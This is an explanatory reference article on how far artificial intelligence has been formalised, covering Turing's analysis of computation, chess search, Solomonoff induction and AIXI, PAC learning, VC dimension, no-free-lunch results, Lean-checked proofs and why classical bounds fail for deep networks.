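# How far artificial intelligence has been formalised, and how its theory differs from applied machine learning

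## What formalising a field means, and the case that AI has been formalised

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as translating a sentence, recognising a face or playing chess. John McCarthy coined the name in the proposal for a 1956 workshop. The proposal rested on the conjecture that intelligence can be formalised, meaning that people can describe every feature of it precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It did not define intelligence, since its aim was to secure funding, as Timothy Nguyen remarks in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Seventy years later, researchers still disagree about how far the conjecture has proved true. Some hold that the mathematics of AI is essentially finished and only engineering remains. Others think the field relies on trial and error, and that its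 theory lags behind its practice.

Most AI systems of the 2020s are models. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input (a photograph, the opening of a sentence) into an output (a label, a guess at the next word). Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. A training procedure sets the parameters by running the model on a large stock of examples, the training data, measuring the error in its outputs and adjusting the parameters to reduce that error. Unlike a plain model, an agent acts, observes what follows and acts again. In the standard set-up, it also receives a reward after each step, a number that measures how well it is doing. The reward can be sparse. For example, a chess-playing agent might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time.

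Narrow AI means a system built for one task or a fixed family of tasks, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that handles about the range of cognitive tasks people do, though its exact definition is disputed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, set the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They judge that current models already surpass people in many respects but are not yet general enough. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, uses "the AI problem" to mean only the problem of building general systems. He writes that one reason so few of his colleagues have tried to define intelligence is that narrow AI does not need a definition. Winning at Go, for example, can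 be defined without defining intelligence.

### Turing's analysis of "computable"

Formalising a notion means replacing it with a mathematical one that people can use to prove or calculate things. The most successful example is Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of computation, and people tend to measure other formalisations against it.

Mathematicians had followed mechanical procedures (long division is one) for millennia and could recognise one when they saw it. This informal understanding was enough for presenting particular procedures, but not for a question that David Hilbert had made famous: does some procedure decide, for any statement of formal logic, whether the statement is provable? Proving that the answer is no requires a proof about all possible procedures, including those nobody has thought of yet, and the informal notion is too imprecise for that.

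Turing began with a person calculating with pencil and paper, and removed every detail that did not affect the calculation. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited stretch of paper at a glance, and have only finitely many states of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine the next step, which is to change a symbol, shift attention a little way along the paper, or enter another state. A Turing machine reduces this process to a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table that fixes the next step for each pair of state and symbol. Turing defined a number as computable if some such machine can go on printing its digits for ever.

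The definition convinced people partly because independent attempts agreed with it, which would be unlikely if each merely reflected its author's taste. Alonzo Church had proposed a definition based on a notation for functions, the lambda calculus. Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion of Jacques Herbrand, had used systems of equations, and Emil Post described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks them. These definitions look very different, but they pick out exactly the same functions. Turing sketched the proof for Church's version in an appendix.

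The other reason is that theorems followed at once. Turing described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine once that machine's table is on its tape. He also answered Hilbert's question in the negative, with a short argument. Suppose some machine could determine, from any other machine's table, whether that machine goes on printing digits for ever. One could then list all computable sequences of binary digits, and compute a new sequence whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth sequence on the list. The new sequence would be computable but missing from a complete list of computable sequences, which is a contradiction. So no such machine can exist, and from this Turing derived that no machine can decide provability either.

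Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks who has written several essays on the history of AI, gives Turing less credit. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he describes the Turing machine as a reformulation of results by Gödel and Church. The point about agreement still holds, because it depends on there being several definitions, not on whose came first.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines capture everything people would call a mechanical procedure. It cannot be proved, because it equates a mathematical notion with an informal one. The evidence for it is Turing's analysis of the human calculator, the agreement of the different definitions of computability, and the absence of any counterexample in ninety years. Similarly, no proof can show that a formal definition of intelligence captures the informal notion, but the definition can be judged by whether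 it has comparable evidence.

### Four standards, tried on chess

People who say that a field "is formalised" can mean different things. A field may have an exact definition of its problem but no usable method, or a method that works well but that nobody can explain. The four standards below distinguish these cases. They are this reference's own, not a classification the field has agreed on.

1. An exact problem statement. Mathematics fixes what counts as a solution, so that a dispute over whether something is one comes down to checking.
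2. A solution in principle, also called an unbounded solution. Someone can write down a procedure that would solve the problem given unlimited computing power.
3. A feasible method with a proof. The procedure runs on real computers in a reasonable time, and a theorem guarantees that it solves the problem or comes within a stated distance of doing so.
4. A theory that predicts the systems actually built. From the description of a system, engineers can calculate how well it will perform before they build or test it.

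The rules of chess, for example, specify which moves are legal, when the game ends and who has won. "Perfect play" can therefore be defined exactly as choosing, in every position, a move that secures the best result the opponent cannot prevent.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how to solve chess in principle in a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play the game. The method uses the tree of all legal continuations from the opening position. The rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so if that draw is always taken, every line of play ends and the tree is finite. Each final position has a value for White: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The values of earlier positions are calculated backwards from these. A position with White to move gets the highest value among the positions one move later, because White will choose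 the move that leads there, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest. Working back to the opening position gives the result of perfect play and a first move that achieves it.

No computer will ever run this procedure on the full game. Shannon put the number of possible games at about $10^{120}$, and calculated that a machine examining one game per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. As a practical substitute, he proposed searching only a few moves ahead and scoring the positions reached by a rule of thumb, such as the balance of pieces.

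A feasible, provably correct method does exist for small parts of the game. To build an endgame table, a program starts from every checkmate possible with a handful of pieces and works backwards, recording each position from which one side can force a win and how long the win takes. These tables are exact, but they now cover only positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, and a full game starts with thirty-two.

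No theorem predicts how strong a chess engine will be. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty-seven years after Shannon's paper, and several new ideas came in between. One was alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Mathematicians have proved that it returns the same value as a full search to the same depth, and that it examines only about the square root of the number of positions if the program happens to try the best moves first. But an engine's strength depends on how good the scoring rule is at the edge of the search and on which lines the program follows further, and engineers measure it by having engines play thousands of games and computing a rating from the results. Genewein and colleagues argue from the history of search that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in chess and almost everywhere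 else outside toy problems, and that the gains came from heuristics and learned estimates that cut the search down.

So programs play chess far better than any human, although the full game meets only the first two standards. In the dispute over AI, those who value theory can point out that Shannon had the right outline decades before computers were powerful enough, and their opponents can reply that the outline left out nearly everything that makes an engine strong.

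### The case that the mathematics is finished

No one disputes that AI uses a lot of mathematics. The preface to the second edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard textbook, describes the field as including logic, probability and continuous mathematics. A field can use all of these and still lack a mathematical account of its own central problem. To say that AI has been formalised is to make the stronger claim that it now has such an account.

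Schmidhuber (2003) wrote in *The New AI* that most AI systems of the previous fifty years had been very limited, based on heuristics, or both, whereas the new methods were "both general and theoretically sound". In 2006, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he announced that AI had "recently become a real formal science". His 2007 essay explains why this should matter. He says a researcher can make a mark either by building a machine that solves an unsolved problem, no matter how, or by proving that an algorithm is optimal for an important class of problems. In his view, heuristics are soon replaced but theorems last. His model is probability theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms made fully formal in 1933 and whose old, provably optimal techniques are still in daily use. Hutter, who worked out much of the theory, expects formalising intelligence to bring the same kind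 of gain. He says that making a vague concept rigorous is usually "a quantum leap forward", as it was for sets, infinity and temperature.

Put together, these writings amount to an argument with four premises.

The case that AI has been formalised starts from the premise that mathematics already defines learning exactly. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff treated learning as predicting the next observation from the data so far. His method considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives shorter programs more weight, and adjusts the weights by the rules of probability as data arrive. It assumes only that some program computes the probabilities of the next observation. Schmidhuber notes that all scientific theories of physics fit this assumption. He contrasts it with conventional statistical learning theory, which often assumes that observations are independent of one another,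 and he finds this quite unrealistic in many cases. Hutter considers Solomonoff's theory an adequate mathematical foundation for induction in general and machine learning in particular.

Rational action, the argument continues, has an exact definition too. An agent acts rationally if it maximises the reward it can expect over the rest of its life, given everything it has seen. In Schmidhuber's notation the quantity to maximise at time $t$ is

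$$u(t) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ h(\le t)\right],$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $T$ is the end of the agent's life, $h(\le t)$ is the history up to now, and $E_\mu$ is the average over possible futures, weighted by the probabilities $\mu$ with which the environment responds. Hutter credits sequential decision theory, and the equation of Richard Bellman at its centre, with a formal solution to this problem. The solution comes with a condition: the agent has to know $\mu$.

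The theory of learning supplies the predictions that the theory of action requires. Schmidhuber reasoned that, given an optimal way to predict, it should be possible to build a machine that always takes the actions with the highest predicted reward. Hutter had already specified such an ideal agent, AIXI, in 2000. In his abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), he claims to give strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". By 2012 he was calling the theory sound and complete, meaning that it has no internal contradictions and that its definition leaves nothing for the user to fill in. Bayesian statistics, for instance, is incomplete in this sense because the user must choose which probabilities to start from.

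The remaining problem is computation. The ideal agent has to weigh infinitely many programs, which no computer can do. The abstract of 2000 calls this the theory's major drawback, and Schmidhuber concedes that the approach is "practically infeasible". Both men treat the ideal agent as a standard for judging practical systems, which can approach it but not reach it.

The argument depends mostly on joining the two theories. Completeness in Hutter's sense supports it less than it may seem to, because a definition can leave nothing open and still define the wrong thing. Turing's case persuaded people because separate attempts converged, and the evidence for convergence is thinner here. Schmidhuber's research grant funded Hutter's work on AIXI, so the theory's two most emphatic advocates are hardly independent. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), a paper about building the programming language Lisp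 out of high-dimensional vectors, calls AIXI the only formal description of AGI that exists. It also observes that people derive the notion of general intelligence from watching what humans do, and "much more loosely than Turing's derivation of universal computation".

Hutter argues that most facets of intelligence, including creativity and reasoning, must emerge from his single definition, but acknowledges that most of these claims are still unproven. He also compares his theory's status to that of superstring theory in physics, as the most promising candidate for a grand unification. The comparison also suggests a weakness, since Schmidhuber had described superstring theory as currently neither verifiable nor falsifiable.

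The premise about computation also obscures a difference between AIXI and chess. Shannon's search would finish on a large enough computer, but AIXI's calculation would not finish on any computer. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually stop changing, but nothing shows when they have stopped. Whether that counts as a solution in principle depends on how generously one reads "unlimited computing power". Even in chess, where the solution in principle was beyond doubt, the "only computation" that remained required half a century of new ideas.

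Universal AI has held up better as a definition than as a forecast of how the field would develop. In 2003 Schmidhuber expected the future to belong to universal or near-universal learners, which would search the space of all algorithms instead of the limited space open to methods such as feedforward neural networks. But the systems that took over the field grew out of neural networks. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, still call universal AI "theoretically well understood", but they acknowledge a significant gap between the theory and today's practice, and grant that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself to build a modern combustion engine. They also suggest that the training of large language models may approximate the universal ideal, in which case practice would have been moving towards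 the theory without its help, though they say their arguments for this are neither complete nor conclusive.

Critics of the claim that AI has been formalised object for different reasons. Some accept that exact theories exist for narrow tasks but deny that anyone has formalised general intelligence, for which existing accounts are, in Nguyen's word, "idealizations". Others say that applied machine learning also lacks a working theory, and call it "alchemy". Still others argue that AI does not need a formal theory, because engineers can build and improve capable systems by experiment and measurement alone.

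## Learning from examples and what the theory guarantees

The best-developed mathematics of learning concerns supervised learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. For example, suppose a spam filter checks every message for twenty warning signs, such as an unknown sender or a link to a new website. A rule is a list of signs, and it flags any message that shows every sign on the list. There are $2^{20}$ possible lists, a little over a million, and the program chooses one after seeing messages that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The set of rules it chooses from is its hypothesis class, written $H$.

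The true error of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a new message. Its training error is the share of the training messages that it mislabels. Users care about the true error, but the program can calculate only the training error, and the two can be far apart. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, imagine a newcomer to an island who has to learn which papayas taste good from their colour and softness. One rule gives every papaya already tasted its known label and labels all the others bad. Its training error is zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, its true error is one half. This failure is called overfitting, and its opposite, performing well on data not seen in training, is called generalisation.

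### Probably approximately correct

The standard definition of successful learning goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant wanted to give learning the kind of precise model that mechanical calculation already had. He used "learning" to mean acquiring a program for a task by any means other than explicit programming. His approach became known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

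In the modern textbook version, a hypothesis class $H$ is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough labelled examples drawn independently from a probability distribution over the inputs, returns a rule whose true error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The algorithm must be able to do this for any error level $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The number of examples it needs may depend only on $H$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so the same number must be enough for every distribution and every labelling that some rule in $H$ reproduces perfectly.

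Both allowances are unavoidable. A finite sample can miss rare cases, so the rule is only approximately correct. The sample can also be thoroughly unrepresentative, so even approximate correctness is only probable. The definition is demanding because the guarantee must hold for every distribution. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, calls it striking that bounds of this kind do not depend on the distribution at all.

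For a finite class, four steps show how many examples are enough.

1. Call a rule bad if its true error exceeds $\varepsilon$. A bad rule labels a random example correctly with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$.
2. The examples are independent, so a bad rule labels all $n$ of them correctly with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
3. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules. The probability that at least one of them gets every example right is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, and so at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
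4. If no bad rule gets every example right, then any rule with zero training error has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$. Requiring $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n} \le \delta$ and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the spam filter, $\ln 2^{20}$ is about 13.9. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 4.6, so the bound is 18.5/0.05, or about 370 messages. After 370 messages, a given bad list has a chance of at most about 6 in a billion of still looking perfect, and the chance that any of a million such lists does is less than 1%. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all rules that fit into a C++ program of a billion bits. At the same settings, the bound for that class is about 14 billion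 examples.

Finding a good list is easy too. The program starts with all twenty signs and crosses off any sign that is missing from some spam message. If a perfect list exists, the signs that remain fit every example. Valiant's definition requires this kind of efficiency, so the running time may grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. He proved that three classes of logical formulae meet this condition, and lists like these are the simplest members of one of them. For such classes, PAC learning satisfies the first three of the four standards, because the problem is stated exactly and a fast method is proved to solve it. Later textbooks usually leave the time limit out of the definition and treat the number of examples and the computation needed as separate questions.

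Real spam does not obey a list of twenty signs. When no rule in the class is perfect, the most an algorithm can promise is to do nearly as well as the best rule available, a version of the theory known as agnostic PAC learning. A single mistake no longer disqualifies a rule, so the program has to compare error rates, and that takes more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the training error of a given rule differs from its true error by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Adding up over the class as before gives

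$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

With about 3,800 messages, the training error of every list is within 0.05 of its true error (again with 99% confidence). But the chosen list's training error might be 0.05 too low while the best list's is 0.05 too high, so the chosen list could be up to 0.1 worse than the best. Guaranteeing a choice within 0.05 of the best requires halving $t$, which raises the number of messages to about 15,300.

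### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

These formulas don't help when $H$ is infinite, as it usually is when rules contain adjustable real numbers. On the papaya island, for example, a rule might declare a papaya tasty if its colour and softness both fall within certain ranges. Each such rule is a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness, and there are infinitely many of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that $4\ln(4/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples, or about 480 at the settings used above, are enough for an algorithm that returns the smallest rectangle enclosing all the tasty examples. Their proof uses a strip along the inside of each edge of the correct rectangle, wide enough that a papaya falls into it with probability $\varepsilon/4$. If the sample contains a papaya from each of the four strips, the algorithm's rectangle can misclassify papayas only inside the strips, so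 its error is at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that the sample misses at least one strip is at most $4(1-\varepsilon/4)^n$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows.

Some infinite classes are learnable because their rules cannot produce every pattern of labels. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. If there is no largest set, the dimension is infinite.

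A threshold rule on a line labels every point to the right of its threshold positive and all others negative. Such rules shatter a single point, because the threshold can lie on either side of it. They cannot shatter two points, because no threshold makes the left point positive and the right one negative, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that label points positive only inside an interval shatter two points but never three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

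Rules that classify points in the plane by which side of a straight line they fall on can shatter the three corners of a triangle, but they cannot shatter any four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Otherwise the points form a four-sided figure, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension is therefore 3. For rules that classify points by whether they fall inside a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, it is 4. These rules shatter four points arranged in a diamond, but given five points, any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains the rest. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable numbers in a rule, but rules that classify points by the sign of a sine wave have only one, the frequency, and their VC dimension is infinite.

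By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of rules with finite VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$ patterns of labels on $n$ points. Straight lines, for example, can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly $10^{30}$ conceivable patterns on 100 points. One can then add up probabilities over patterns instead of rules. However, two rules can agree on all the training examples and differ elsewhere. The classical proof therefore uses a hypothetical second sample of the same size and compares each rule's errors on the two samples, so that only the labels of these $2n$ points matter.

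For classification with two labels, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved this in *Learnability and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), using Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's work of 1971. To determine whether a class is learnable, one can therefore study how it labels finite sets of points instead of considering every distribution and algorithm. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, but the resulting bounds are too loose to be informative for modern neural networks.

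### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem shows why a learning algorithm needs a hypothesis class and can't just consider every possible rule. The course text *Statistical Learning Theory* states a version that holds for any learning algorithm, any number of examples $m$, and any set of more than $2m$ possible inputs. In every such case, there is a distribution, with labels that some function reproduces perfectly, for which the algorithm has a true error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

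The proof uses $2m$ equally likely inputs and labels each by a coin toss. After $m$ examples, the algorithm has seen at most half of the inputs. On the rest, its rule is right half the time on average, whatever the algorithm does, because the examples carry no information about those coin tosses. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4. Since this is an average over all labellings, at least one labelling gives an average error of 1/4 or more. For that labelling, the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because it can never exceed 1.

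The same argument proves half of the theorem about VC dimension. A class that shatters $2m$ points contains every labelling of them, so $m$ examples are not enough to learn it. If the VC dimension is infinite, this holds for every $m$, so no number of examples is enough.

The theorem allows for an algorithm that does well on most problems people care about, because in those problems the labels of new cases are related to the labels of old ones. It also does not refute Solomonoff's universal method of prediction, because the amount of data that method may need depends on the length of the program that generates the data, whereas PAC learning requires a single number of examples, fixed in advance, for the whole class.

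### Boosting and support vector machines

Learning theory has also produced practical methods. According to the encyclopedia article *Computational learning theory*, PAC theory inspired boosting and VC theory led to support vector machines. Both methods were among the most popular in machine learning before deep neural networks became dominant.

Boosting started as a theoretical question. Suppose an algorithm can find only weak rules, say ones that are right 60% of the time, but can do so for any distribution of examples. Can it be used to build an algorithm that reaches any accuracy? Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can, and he and Yoav Freund later developed a practical version, AdaBoost. It repeatedly finds a weak rule for the weighted examples, then gives more weight to those the rule got wrong. The final rule is a weighted vote of the weak rules. If each weak rule beats guessing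 by at least $\gamma$ on its weighted examples, the training error after $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-2\gamma^2 T}$. With rules that are right 60% of the time, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and 296 rounds are enough to fit 370 examples perfectly. Paul Viola and Michael Jones used boosting to build a face detector fast enough for live video.

A support vector machine separates two groups of points with the straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the points at the edge of the gap, the support vectors, determine where the line goes. Removing any other example and retraining leaves the line unchanged, and the line still labels the removed example correctly. It follows that if samples of 1,000 separable examples produce 30 support vectors on average, the average true error after training on 999 examples is at most 30/1,000, or 3%, regardless of the number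 of dimensions. Training is also feasible, because efficient optimisation methods can find the widest gap.

### Where the guarantees stop

All these guarantees apply only to new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, say this is one reason the definition is less demanding than it looks, because an algorithm can ignore cases that almost never occur in training and contribute almost nothing to the error. But a filter with a true error of 5% may mislabel every message of a type that makes up 5% of the mail. If spammers switch to that type until it makes up half of the mail, the error rises to about 50%, and the guarantee no longer applies because the distribution has changed. The lecture notes *Theoretical Machine Learning* list a related drawback of the model, that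 the examples must not come from an adversary. Schmidhuber's complaint that it is often unrealistic to treat observations as independent applies here too.

Computation sets another limit. A learner could in principle try every rule in a finite class, but the class may be far too large to search. If one of the logical formulae that fit into 10,000 bits is perfect, the finite-class bound shows that about 139,000 examples are enough to learn it with an error of at most 5%. An exhaustive search, however, might have to try $2^{10{,}000}$ formulae. Pitt and Valiant, in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can learn even rules of the form "all of these features, or all of those" if it has to state its answer in the same form. A fast algorithm does exist if the answer may take a different form.

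Kearns and Valiant proved hardness results that hold whatever form the learner's answer takes, by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a function that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, but only she has the secret key for decrypting them quickly. Eve, the eavesdropper, can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each encrypted message paired with its original is a labelled example of the decryption function. A fast algorithm that learned this function from examples would let Eve read Alice's messages. A small circuit with the key built in can compute the function, so the obstacle to learning it is computing time, not a shortage of information.

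Valiant had sketched a similar argument in 1984 for circuits in general. The later paper extends it to much simpler classes: logical formulae, finite automata, and constant-depth threshold circuits, which Kearns and Valiant describe as simplified neural networks. A fast learning algorithm for any of these classes could be used to break the RSA cryptosystem, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. The results depend on the unproven assumption that RSA is hard to break. They also concern the worst case. Some functions in each class are hard to learn under some distributions, but those distributions need not resemble real data such as photographs and sentences.

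One limit comes from set theory. In *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues studied a broad setting that includes classification and regression. The paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 under a different title. In their motivating example, a website has to choose the advertisement whose target audience visits most often, after seeing only a sample of visitors. The general task, which they called EMX for "estimating the maximum", is to find a set with nearly the highest probability in a given family of sets when the distribution is unknown.

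In the critical case, the points are the real numbers between 0 and 1, and the unknown distribution is concentrated on finitely many of them. The learner has to use a sample to name a finite set whose probability under that distribution is more than 2/3. It cannot just return the sample, because the distribution may be spread over far more points than the sample contains.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a problem about compression. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends some of them to Bob, who must name a finite set that contains everything Alice received. With whole numbers, she sends the largest one, and Bob names every number up to it. With real numbers, this method fails because infinitely many lie below any positive one. Whether a fixed number of points is always enough depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real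 numbers. If there are none, which is the continuum hypothesis, two points are enough. If there are infinitely many, no fixed number is enough. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, do not determine how many sizes lie in between, so they do not determine whether the class is learnable. Therefore, no quantity like the VC dimension can characterise learnability in this setting.

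Lev Reyzin hoped in a commentary in *Nature* that results like this would bring the field "a healthy dose of humility". Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, objected that the learning functions in the proof are arbitrary and that nobody can compute them. He showed that if they must be Borel measurable, a mild regularity condition, no learner exists, whether or not the continuum hypothesis is true. He thought Ben-David and colleagues should have titled their paper "EMX-learning is impossible". He also pointed out that the advertising problem does not need real numbers. With fractions, which can be arranged in a list, Alice can send whichever of her points comes last in the list. Hart's objection is persuasive as regards practice, and Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that their case may not arise in applications.

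Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, distinguishes this kind of independence from undecidability in Turing's sense, where no machine can answer every instance of a question. Learnability is undecidable in that sense too. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a class is learnable, even in ordinary two-label classification. This matters less in practice than it may seem, because people can usually choose the hypothesis class.

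### Checking the proofs by machine

Since about 2020, researchers have been rewriting parts of learning theory for proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. This check shows that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of real mail or photographs. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) describes an early project in which Joseph Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean in 2021 that thresholds on a line are PAC learnable. Even this textbook example raised unexpected problems, because the usual proofs take for granted that certain sets are measurable, meaning regular enough to have a probability.

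The gap matters for the theorem about VC dimension, whose proof involves the event that some rule in the class does much worse on the second sample than on the first. If the class is uncountable, this event may not have a well-defined probability. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) presents a class with VC dimension 1 and an algorithm that always fits the training examples but does not PAC learn the class. An earlier example relied on the continuum hypothesis, but this one needs only the standard axioms of set theory. A finite VC dimension therefore does not guarantee that every algorithm that fits the training examples will PAC learn the class, unless the class also satisfies a regularity condition.

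Classes that people use in practice are unlikely to cause trouble. In *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, Gupta (2026) proved in Lean that the event has a well-defined probability whenever a rule's output depends measurably on its parameters and input together. Thresholds, lines and rectangles all meet this condition. He writes that, besides checking the proof, working in Lean forced him to state the condition at the right level of generality.

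AI systems now do much of the work of formalising proofs. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to produce about 30,000 lines of Lean in roughly 500 hours of supervised work. The researchers planned the proofs and broke them into lemmas, and the agent wrote out the formal steps. Their library covers the tools used to prove sharper bounds than those derived above, and it includes arguments that textbooks skip. They say the formalisation of this framework was still in its infancy when they began.

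Some recent results have machine-checked proofs. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026), on classification with more than two labels, comes with about 4,500 lines of Lean covering its main upper and lower bounds. The Lean proof assumes one lemma and omits a later extension of the results.

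## Why deep networks fall outside the classical guarantees

A neural network computes its output in layers, and a deep network has many layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters. Engineers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent. After each small random batch of examples, they move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are.

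Deep networks often have more parameters than training examples, and the bounds for finite classes then guarantee nothing. A network with 1,649,402 parameters of 32 bits each has about $2^{52{,}800{,}000}$ possible settings. If it learns from 50,000 images, adding up Hoeffding's inequality over all the settings limits the gap between training error and true error to about 19, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1. Lowering this limit to 0.05 would take about 7.3 billion images. Yet a network of this size, trained on 50,000 photographs, labels about 86% of new ones correctly.

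### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a better count, one that allowed for many of those settings computing nearly the same function, would not help. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several standard networks on the correct labels, then again after replacing every training label with a random one. Because the random labels have no connection with the pictures, one would expect training to fail or at least to slow down a lot.

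A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, learned to reproduce the labels of all 50,000 training images, whether those labels were real or random. Its accuracy on the test images was 85.75% after training on the real labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate and all other settings the same, and training on the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

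This result makes every bound that depends only on the hypothesis class uninformative for this network. Such a bound limits the true error to the training error plus a penalty, which depends on the class, the number of examples and the failure probability. The bound has to hold for every distribution, including one that labels the photographs at random. Under that distribution any rule mislabels 90% of new images, but the network's training error is zero, so the penalty must be at least 0.9. The penalty is the same when the labels are real, because the class and the number of images are the same. The bound therefore allows an error of 90% for a network whose measured error is 14%. Bounds based on the VC dimension fail in this way, and so do those based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the rules in a class can fit random labels.

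Class size also doesn't predict which networks will do better on new data. A plain network with three hidden layers and 1,735,178 parameters fitted the real training labels perfectly too, but classified only about 52% of the test images correctly.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation, which means restricting or penalising complicated solutions during training, is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Inception did somewhat better with two such techniques (89.05%), but it generalised well without them. One of them, a penalty on large weights, did not stop the network from fitting random labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that, since training succeeds even on random labels, a proof that training converges may reveal nothing about generalisation.

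### Uniform convergence and its failure

Most of the classical bounds, including the one for imperfect spam lists, rest on uniform convergence, which requires training error and true error to be close for every rule in the class at once. After Zhang and colleagues' experiment, theorists tried to keep using uniform convergence by applying it to a smaller class of rules. Gradient descent never reaches most of the rules that a network could represent, and it seems to favour some kinds of solution over others, a tendency known as its implicit bias. Uniform convergence might therefore hold for the rules that training finds.

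Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first tested the resulting bounds, many of which depend on how far the weights have moved from their random starting values. They trained a five-layer network on different amounts of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With $n$ examples, the test error fell roughly in proportion to $1/n^{0.43}$, but the bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, so the guarantee weakened as the network improved. They had updated the weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

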